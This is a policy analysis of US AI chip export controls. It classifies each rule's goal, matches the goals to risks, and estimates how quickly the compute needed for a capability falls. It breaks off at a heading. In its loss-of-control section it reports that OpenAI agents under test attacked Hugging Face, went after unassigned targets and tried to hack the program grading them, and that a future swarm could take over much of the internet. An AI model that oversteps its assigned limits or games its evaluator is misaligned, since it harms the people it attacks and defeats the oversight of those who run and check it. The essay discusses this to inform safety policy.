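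BIS has changed its account of what the 2023 control prohibited. In the November preamble, it said the control already applied where a Chinese company was the buyer or rented more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invited violators to report themselves. But the 2023 text did not expressly cover computing sold as a service, and for several years companies built data centres in South-East Asia on the understanding that this was allowed. In its announcement, BIS said the new rule was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, and at their direction, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue it. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce it.

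Supporters in Congress had fewer doubts about the purpose. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing a loophole and helping to keep American leadership in AI. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster describe all the controls since 2022 as an effort to deny Chinese companies the compute for frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes. That seems a fair reading of the limits, though it is broader than the military reason BIS gave in the early years.

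The table applies the test to each measure. "Still" means that the number stays the same until someone amends it.

| Measure | Purpose as stated | What the limit does as the frontier moves | Whom it binds | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan's speech, September 2022 | A gap: as large a lead as possible | Sets no limit | Nobody | Frontier-relative, with no number |
| BIS rule, October 2022 | End uses: weapons, military modernisation, human rights abuses | Still | Buyers in China | Military purpose; in effect a widening gap per chip |
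| BIS rules, October 2023 | End use: military advantage | Still, on a revised measure | Companies based in China and other embargoed countries, wherever they operate; shipments to 43 countries | As for 2022, with wider reach |
| BIS rules, December 2024 | Delay to China's advanced AI; damage to its chip industry | Still | Mainly Chinese chipmakers and their suppliers | Delay, with no capability or length of time named |
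| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Named dangers (chemical, biological, cyber) and adversaries' access | Mixed: fixed caps by country, shares for cloud companies, a fixed threshold for models | The whole world, in three tiers | Both goals |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Denial to adversaries; exports to allies | Sets no limit | Nobody | Neither goal stated precisely; market share |
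| H200 decision, December 2025 | National security, jobs, revenue | Implies a gap of a generation or more | Nvidia and approved buyers in China | Sliding scale in practice, with a commercial purpose |
| BIS rule, January 2026 | A gap: China's computing power not to exceed America's | Chip limits still; cap follows US purchases of the same chip | Exporters to buyers in China and Macau | Frontier-relative, with a weak target |
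| BIS rule, November 2026 | No circumvention of existing rules | Still, at 12 million TPP | Foreign data centres serving companies based in China, other embargoed countries or Macau; chip shipments to five more countries | Neither goal stated; supports whatever the other rules pursue |

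## Which goal fits which risk

The dangers that officials have cited since 2022 don't all require the same control. Before choosing one, a government needs to know whom it has to stop, what they must not be able to do, and how long the control has to last. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that individuals might make biological weapons with AI, that autocratic states might use it for repression, and that AI systems might seize power themselves, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*. Chip controls could be relevant to all three dangers, but a control that helps with one may do almost nothing about another.

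### Misuse by criminals, terrorists and small states

The fixed-capability goal fits the risk that a terrorist uses an AI model to make a dangerous pathogen, but it has to cover everyone. The harm depends on the absolute capability of the terrorist's model, so the terrorist is just as dangerous if the best American model is a year ahead.

Very few criminals will train a large model. They will rent, steal or download one that somebody else trained, so a compute limit can stop them only indirectly, by stopping the developers of those models. This is the main reason Chinese developers matter for this risk. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, an edited podcast episode, notes that most Chinese companies publish their best models. Any worrying ability in an American model should therefore appear in a Chinese one, free to download, about six months later.

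Suppose an American company's model reaches Capability X in January, and the company keeps the model on its own servers, where it can refuse dangerous requests. With a lag of six months, a Chinese company reaches it in July and publishes its model, and a criminal group has a copy by August. If tighter chip controls stretched the lag to a year, the group would get its copy the following February. The six-month delay helps if somebody uses it to prepare, but the group still ends up with Capability X. A longer lead doesn't delay the group at all if an American company publishes such a model first, or if the group steals one.

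In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects open models on consumer hardware to eventually pose today's frontier risks unless governments intervene. Preventing misuse was also part of the original case for controlling compute. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, recounts how researchers who worried about misuse in general, including by terrorists, came to focus on China around 2021 and 2022. The essay argues that this change was clearly misguided, which seems right as far as misuse goes. But it also calls for the whole industry to publish its model weights, which would give terrorists access to any dangerous capability too.

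Delay is more useful against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. A model that can find software flaws can help the software's maker as well as an attacker, and once the maker has repaired a flaw and customers have installed the repair, the attacker can no longer use it. So it matters a lot whether defenders get the capability first, and even a six-month lead may prevent a good deal of harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues more generally that well-built AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against misused AI. But hospitals and factories run old equipment that nobody updates, and defenders have to find every flaw while an attacker needs only one.

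Protecting people from a new disease takes longer than patching software, because someone has to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. Even in the rush against Covid-19, the first vaccines took most of a year to be approved, and an attacker can choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't cover. A six-month delay would leave the world about as exposed as before. The control would have to last for years, long enough for governments to put in place defenses such as better ventilation, early detection and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

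Governments can also tolerate more leakage with cyberattacks than with biological attacks. Thousands of gangs break into computers for money, so a control that keeps a good model from nine in ten of them prevents much of the damage, and society can probably live with the rest. Hardly anyone wants to start a plague, but one group that succeeded could kill millions, so a control that stopped nine in ten such groups might still leave a risk that no government would accept. But a would-be bioterrorist also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Governments can restrict some of these too, and those restrictions don't automatically weaken when training AI models gets cheaper.

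A small state can afford more than a gang can, perhaps enough to train its own model. But it would have to buy thousands of chips from a few suppliers, and export controls are good at catching purchases like that. Other governments can also threaten to retaliate against a state, which doesn't work well against a gang whose members they can't find. Neither export controls nor threats help if the state can download a model that does what it needs.

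### Rivalry between great powers

Military strength is mostly relative. Whether a radar is good enough, for example, depends on the aircraft it has to find. The frontier-relative goal therefore fits military rivalry better, and the control has to restrict the rival country's developers and armed forces for as long as the rivalry lasts. People dispute how much a lead of a few months is worth.

Under ordinary conditions, a lead in AI models may not be worth much. Armed forces take years to adopt new technology, so getting a better model six months earlier may make no difference on a battlefield. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models is supposed to become military domination, and why people treat it as decisive while paying less attention to manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. McGee, in *China’s Robots vs. America’s Chatbots*, thinks the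 United States could lose out even while it has the most advanced models, because Chinese companies are putting "good enough" AI into factories and hospitals across the economy.

That is an argument against measuring the lead in months, but chips still matter, because a country that wants AI everywhere needs a lot of them to run it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers the real American advantage to be about nine times China's AI compute, not a few months of research. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several defenders against every Chinese attacker. If China put half its compute into research and American developers matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over (8.5 units against 0.5, counting China's total as 1). On this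 view, a chip control can serve the frontier-relative goal even while the gap between the best models closes.

The argument that a lead of a few months matters depends on AI speeding up its own development, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. As models improve, they do more of the work of building the next models, so progress accelerates. If two developers are on the same path, one six months behind the other, and research speeds up tenfold, those six months contain five years of progress at the old rate. The laggard is still six months behind, but its models may be far less capable than the leader's for as long as the speed-up lasts. The lead is decisive if the leader can use that period to gain an advantage the laggard can never undo.

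Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the military version of this argument in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, to give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Politicians have adopted the conclusion, usually without the reasoning. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so every month counted.

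There are doubts about each step. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much it would speed up growth in AI's capabilities. Research doesn't divide neatly among more workers or chips, so by Parrack's estimate, a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research only about 1.9 times as fast. Parrack also writes that much or all of the American lead could vanish overnight if China can steal models or research secrets.

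Even if the leader pulls away, it still has to turn better models into lasting power, and its rival may act first. The Cairo Review article warns that a government might attack its rival's data centres, with software or missiles, if it thought the rival was close to such an advantage, and that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, contains a similar warning about sabotage, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories and alliances irrelevant.

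If the race does have a finishing line, the number of chips a country can gather for one laboratory matters more than the ratio of the two countries' total compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. But the largest American training runs used roughly 100,000 chips at the time, and CSIS judged that China could probably gather enough in one place for one laboratory to match them. The American lead, threefold in number and larger once chip quality is counted, would not have prevented that. CSIS expected the lead to matter more by 2030, when a single frontier model might need millions of chips.

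### The Brookings argument

Brookings' February 2026 commentary, *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, starts from the same link between a lead of months and superintelligence but reaches the opposite policy. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman had written in *Foreign Affairs* that much depends on whether AI progress accelerates towards superintelligence or plateaus for a long time. If it accelerates, they would tighten the controls as far as anyone can enforce them. Brookings agrees that the pace of progress matters. If superintelligence were imminent and only the best American chips could reach it, a few years' delay for China might give the United States a permanent advantage, and a blockade might have made sense.

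The commentary then claims that AI is not in that situation. It says that scaling, or building better models by using more compute and data, seemed to have stalled. The big language models had become hard to tell apart in practice, and some analysts called them commodities. The Chinese company Zhipu had built GLM-5, which had coding abilities similar to American products, entirely on Chinese chips. It concludes that strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs, without producing a decisive lead.

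Later evidence weighs against the factual part. By September, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He runs a company that profits if people believe this, so his word alone isn't enough. But Fist and colleagues also describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, with capabilities doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, but it is hard to describe as a plateau.

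It could still be true that the case for strict controls fails if superintelligence isn't imminent. That argument is strongest if progress stops, because a lead in compute matters less and less once AI performance reaches a ceiling. But AI could also keep improving steadily for decades without a sudden leap. Nobody would then win outright, but having nine times as many AI workers would still be a large economic and military advantage. Brookings goes from "no superintelligence soon" to "no strong reason for strict controls" without addressing this middle case, which may be the most likely one.

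The harm Brookings fears also depends on how fast Chinese chipmakers can fill the gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, in which Huawei reaches 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic favours strict controls, so it had a reason to choose that analysis, but Huawei would have to do many times better than the analysis suggests to replace what Nvidia might have sold.

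A government that doesn't know which of these worlds it is in should also consider that it can lift a ban later but can't take back chips it has already let a rival install. That favours strictness while the question is open, though not overwhelmingly, because a Chinese chip industry that developed under the ban would also be hard to undo.

### Absolute levels between states

Some capabilities would be dangerous in a rival's hands however far behind the rival was. The clearest case is a threat to nuclear forces. Nuclear powers keep some of their weapons on submarines or mobile launchers so that an enemy can't destroy all of them in a first strike. Suppose an AI system could find these weapons by combining satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted signals. If China had such a system, American submarines would be in danger even if American AI were two years ahead. The United States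 could use its lead to look for better ways to hide its submarines, but it would have to find them in time.

Between states, then, this risk calls for a fixed-capability goal. The control would need to bind only a few actors, but it would have no obvious end date. It isn't clear that AI can do any of this, because the oceans are hard to see into and the armed forces that know most about the subject don't publish. Chip limits may also be a poor way to control this risk, since a program that recognises the sound of a submarine may need far less compute than a frontier language model.

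It would also be dangerous for the United States to be able to find China's missiles, because Beijing would then have a reason to build more of them or to use them early in a crisis. A government that wants a stable balance might therefore prefer that nobody, including itself, had the capability. Export controls can't achieve that because they restrict only the other side.

### Loss of human control

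Amodei wrote his September essay in response to an accident as well as to the speed of progress. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his account, the agents attacked targets nobody had assigned, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack did little damage. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

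If a certain level of capability is dangerous because nobody knows how to control a system that has it, that level is the same for an American company as for a Chinese one. The leader will reach it first, so the leader is the actor that most needs to be stopped from training such a system before learning to control it. Export controls don't stop American companies from doing this. Nobody can say how long the restraint must last, because that depends on how quickly researchers learn to make such systems safe.

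A lead over rivals can help here, but only if the leader spends it on going slower. Amodei's plan has three steps:

- Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
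- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He calls this pacing, and says it doesn't mean halting training. In his view a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of the time to learn about the risks of later ones was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are good enough to learn from. He believes that giving researchers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

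In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei concedes that the American lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down. The limit is easy to work out. Say the leader would need T months at full speed to reach the dangerous level, and the rival is L months behind and keeps going at full speed. The rival arrives after T + L months. If the leader doesn't want to arrive after the rival, it can add at most

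(T + L) − T = L

months to its own schedule, however it spreads the slowdown. With a lead of six or seven months, that is well short of a year or two.

The limit is looser if the rival's progress depends on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind now but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work, for example by training on the outputs of American models. They have less to follow when the leader slows down, so on these figures the extra time could be as much as 13 or 14 months, which just reaches the bottom of Amodei's range.

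ChinaTalk also argues that slowing down would shorten the American lead less than people expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. The newsletter cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories' 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. If the relationship holds evenly, each of the four doublings in that advantage adds a little over three months, so American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose about three of those 13 months. These figures rest on scarce evidence about how much Chinese companies have copied, so they could be much too high or much too low.

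Export controls therefore help prevent loss of control by increasing L. Amodei wants them kept and tightened for this reason. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs limits on chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against theft. But a larger L does not help prevent loss of control if the leader continues at full speed.

Some people expect a lead to improve safety even without an agreement to slow down. Aschenbrenner argues that a tight race would force everyone to abandon caution, and Anthropic, in a paper on US-China competition in 2028, hopes that a "commanding lead" would avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck contest. But in 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when American models were already about half a year ahead of China's, which counts against relying on a lead for safety. OpenAI's closest competitors are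 other American companies, and a national lead doesn't relieve the pressure they put on each other.

### Objections to pacing

The most serious objection is that a year or two is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is nowhere near that long, he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary (some proposals would cap the size of training runs internationally). He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and go back to racing slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei wrote in November that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great and he believes it can be built safely.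 The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it can be built safely. How much a lead of months can reduce this risk depends heavily on who is right. Export controls and a voluntary slowdown might be nearly enough if researchers need one year, but no plausible chip control would give them ten.

Others doubt that anyone would ever use the lead to slow down. Amodei, like Sullivan in 2022, wants the lead to be as large as possible. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development. President Trump's reaction to the essay fits that worry.

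A slowdown is also hard to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's idea of a speed limit on self-improvement with the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. Outside evaluators with access could tell the difference, which is a good reason to start by admitting them, but China has not agreed to admit any. Measurement is a problem even among allies. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier that companies are supposed to pace, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

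Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects that Amodei's company is winning the race and shouldn't set its speed. He is objecting more to self-regulation than to slowing down, and Amodei has since proposed legislation and written that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly. The plan does ask for both tighter controls on China and China's cooperation, and the controls make that cooperation harder to get.

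Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they describe how it should work if it becomes necessary. The government would specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They also want a longer lead over China to gain time. Thresholds and a longer lead suit the risk better together than either does alone, because the thresholds constrain the leader at an absolute level and the lead gives it time to comply.

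The table matches each risk with a goal. Failure here means that the harm has become possible, even if nobody has broken a rule.

| Risk | Goal that fits | Actors a control has to bind | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by criminals or small states | Fixed-capability, for long enough to repair the most important software | Every developer that might publish such a model or lose it to thieves | Attackers have the capability while hospitals and power companies still run software with known flaws |
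| Biological weapons | Fixed-capability, for years | The same developers, in every country, with almost no leaks | One group gets a model that can guide it to a pathogen before the world has defences |
| Great-power rivalry | Frontier-relative | The rival's developers and armed forces, including through chips they rent abroad | The rival's models match the leader's, or the rival can run as many of them |
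| Threat to nuclear forces | Fixed-capability between states | Nuclear-armed rivals, and ideally the leader too | A government believes it could destroy another's nuclear weapons in a first strike |
| Loss of human control | Fixed-capability for everyone; a lead helps only if the leader spends it on going slower | The leading developers first, then whoever follows them | A company trains a system it can't control, perhaps while its country's lead is larger than ever |

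## Estimating the compute a capability needs and how fast it falls

A government that wants to keep a capability out of reach has to know how much compute the capability takes, and how quickly better methods are reducing that amount. Nobody can look up either number, so analysts estimate them in four steps:

1. Choose a measurable stand-in for the capability, usually a score on a test.
2. Find the first model that reached the score.
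3. Estimate how much compute its developer used to train it.
4. Reduce that figure by a yearly rate for the time that has passed since.

If the first model took R_0 operations and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

R(t) = R_0 / g^t

If the estimate of R_0 is twice the true value, the answer will also be double what it should be, however many years pass. An error in g compounds over the years because the formula raises g to a power.

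### Finding a starting figure

Tests are poor measures of the capabilities that worry governments most. A computer can mark a thousand multiple-choice questions about viruses in seconds, but testing whether a model could coach a novice through growing a virus would take a long and delicate laboratory trial. Developers also train their models towards popular tests, and test questions leak into training data. A newer, smaller model may then match an older one's score without matching its ability, which makes the capability seem to need less compute than it does.

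Most tests also become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have rarely taken the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise on that test, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The scale predicts most scores fairly well, but a single number hides particular strengths. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better on a coding test than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that uses images. A dangerous capability may depend on just such a strength.

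The first model to reach a score may have used more compute than it needed. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, ran into this problem in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). In his data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass one of the score levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with much less compute, though nobody had made training ten times as efficient in a week. If several models reach a level at about the same time, an estimate is safer when it starts from the one that used the least compute rather than the one that came first.

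The usual formula for training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The makers of the strongest closed models often publish neither number, and outside estimates can be badly wrong. An early version of Scher's analysis estimated that the compute needed for a capability fell 200-fold a year, largely because a database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models, as he explains in the full post.

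The formula also counts only pre-training, the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later training that makes a model useful. It also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model in distillation, where a larger model supplies training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of that model's training compute. That 3% is the right figure for somebody who has access to the larger model, but it is far too low for somebody who doesn't.

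### Estimates of the yearly rate

For several years, the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. The figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others that used hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training. The study found that the compute needed fell about 22,000-fold over that period.

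The Epoch AI review, by one of the study's authors, accepts a serious objection to it. The study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. After adding newer data, the review gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 for the threefold figure.

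Ho and colleagues made a new estimate in December 2025 with their common scale. They assume that a model's capability depends on its training compute F and on the quality of its methods, b:

C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute buys. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with log F lower by Δb / k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, on the assumption that models of one generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

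exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, because it rests on 12 models from one company. The first generation implies a decline of about 5-fold a year, the second about 4-fold, and the third about 20-fold. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress.

Scher's method needs fewer assumptions. He scored models from 2023 to 2025 with an index that averages ten tests. At each of about a dozen score levels, he kept only the models that had used less training compute than any earlier model at that level, and fitted a line through them. The median slope was a 16-fold decline in compute a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of the data gave about 60-fold. The slopes at individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some lines run through only two or three models. After also considering other research, MIRI settled on a decline of about 20-fold a year,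 with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. He also suspected that the result was driven by Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, two models trained with a lot of compute and rather inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that part of the criticism. He still thought the figures were too high, partly because newer models are better prepared for the tests. For one strong DeepSeek model's score, Scher forecast a 20-fold decline over the following year and Shah forecast about 13-fold. Both thought threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

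The Epoch AI review's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Its author warns that he might give a different guess on another day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more conservative range of 2- to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study.

The table shows how much the choice matters by giving the requirement two years later for a capability whose first model needed 10^25 FLOP. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At a third of that speed, the original training run would keep about 3,900 H100s busy for three months.

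| Estimate | Yearly decline | Stated range | FLOP needed after two years | H100s running for three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 430 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 110 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 10^23 | 39 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2 to 200, around an overall view of 20 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 15 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | as above | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1 |

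An exporter might notice an order for 430 chips from an unknown customer. Nobody can police the sale of a single chip.

Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress still differ by a factor of about ten, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional compute, and it did in 49% of cases. Estimates disagreed more about this rate than about any other input to his model, and knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The measured rates also come from models released up to 2025. AI companies report that their own systems now speed up their research, so the current rate may be higher than any average of past years.

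### Catching up and leading

Estimates disagree partly because they measure two different things. Some measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Others measure frontier progress, which is how much leading developers gain from better methods beyond what their extra compute alone would have given them.

Catch-up is simpler to measure than frontier progress, because it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating what older methods would have achieved with today's compute, which nobody tried at the time. Researchers usually estimate this by training a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolating.

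There are several reasons to expect catch-up to be faster. Followers can train on the outputs of a model that already has the capability (a later section covers this). They also know the capability is achievable, and often roughly how the leader achieved it. Leaders tend to waste compute because being first matters more to them than being efficient, while followers can take time to find a method that uses less compute.

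The best evidence on the difference comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. It separates the effects of training compute, release date and developer on each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's score at the start and 88% at the end, so better methods contributed little to advancing the frontier.

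Below the frontier, however, the compute needed for a score of 15% (after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold among the ten main developers, and about 8,000-fold when the researchers included smaller developers. The data cover a little over two years from the first model that reached the score, so these declines come to roughly 6-fold and 60-fold a year, close to the central figures of Ho and colleagues and of Scher. The match may be partly luck, since weak models can reach 15%. But it suggests that some of the published estimates are compatible and differ in whose models they count.

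The average developer improved more slowly than either of these. Methods shared across the field made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last parts of the period, a gain of about 3.5-fold a year. Even two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

The catch-up rate is the right one for a fixed-capability goal, because the government wants to stop actors from repeating something that others have already done. If the goal is to keep a capability from everyone, the relevant models are those that reached it with the least compute, whoever trained them. A gang won't invent the most efficient training recipe, but it could use one that a single developer has invented and published. If the goal is to keep a capability from one country's developers, a middle figure may be more appropriate, particularly if they can't copy from the leaders' models.

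### Methods that pay off only at scale

A yearly rate leaves out differences in how much better methods help small and large training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent advances, which give similar savings to small and large runs, from compute-dependent ones. Compute-dependent advances help little at small scale, or even make results worse, but help more as the run grows.

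Their main example of a compute-dependent advance is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. It compares every word in a passage with every other word, which is a lot of work for a small model, but it processes all the words at once, so large groups of chips can share the work. Another example is the mixture-of-experts design, which gives a model many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each word. Their compute-independent examples include better ways to encode the order of words and a faster way to run the Transformer's comparisons on a chip. When they trained small models, the compute-independent advances together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5, while the compute-dependent ones made performance worse until the models got bigger.

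In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the 22,000-fold gain since 2012 they could reproduce. They compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, and added or removed later improvements one at a time. At small scale, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Multiplying the gains from each improvement would have predicted a 21.7-fold advantage, so the improvements overlap. At a stricter level of performance, which takes more compute, the advantage grew to 29-fold.

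Extending the curves to 2023 budgets gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Two compute-dependent changes produced 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the switch to Transformers and a better rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, for dividing compute between a larger model and more data.

If this is right, a fixed-capability control may last longer than a constant rate implies. Suppose a capability needs 10^25 FLOP today. The requirement would fall quickly at first, because new methods save the most on large runs, then more slowly as it approached 10^21 and the same methods saved less. Ho and colleagues also raise this possibility, but they lacked the data to test it and assumed one rate at every scale. Barnett's scenario, in which a single consumer graphics card trains a dangerous model, depends on the low-compute end of the curve, which researchers understand least.

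There are two reasons not to rely heavily on this result. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, so the result for 2023 budgets is an enormous extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also left out post-training and ran no experiments on data quality, which may explain most of recent progress, according to the Epoch AI review. Small models seem to have gained a great deal from good data, especially data that larger models produced.

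### Whether a chip limit slows the research itself

Researchers need compute to discover better methods as well as to use them. If a control left a rival's researchers short of compute, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more slowly, at least for that rival. Barnett tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

He listed 36 advances in pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, two strong open models with detailed technical reports. For each advance, he added up the compute used by the experiments in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware. The Transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, each much slower than an H100. A quarter of the advances took a negligible number of operations, usually because they ran the same calculation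 more efficiently. But some of these still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way to split training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 advances would have been possible under a compute cap. He considered caps on total operations from about 10^18 to 10^24 FLOP, and caps on hardware from a fraction of one H100 to about a thousand. About half of the advances would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or under a cap of eight H100s. Both caps are far tighter than any export control, and he concludes that US chip controls are unlikely to slow the rate of algorithmic progress in rival states.

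The study counts advances without weighting them by importance, so half of the advances could account for nearly all of the gains or almost none. The Transformer would have fitted easily under the eight-chip cap, which suggests that even a very valuable idea can start with little compute. But Sanderson's group, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances, because small versions didn't show what they could do. Both can be true if inventing a method takes little compute and proving that it works at scale takes a lot. Barnett's totals include only the experiments in the original papers, so they leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing at full size. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully.

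The compute used to develop new advances is also growing, by about 2.5-fold a year for total operations and 2.1-fold for hardware. If that continues, the typical advance in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might noticeably slow research by then, though it would be 10 to 100 times smaller than the hardware used for the frontier models of 2025. For a government estimating g today, it seems safest to assume that chip controls leave the rate almost unchanged. A rival can also use methods that others publish instead of rediscovering them.

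### Reasoning models

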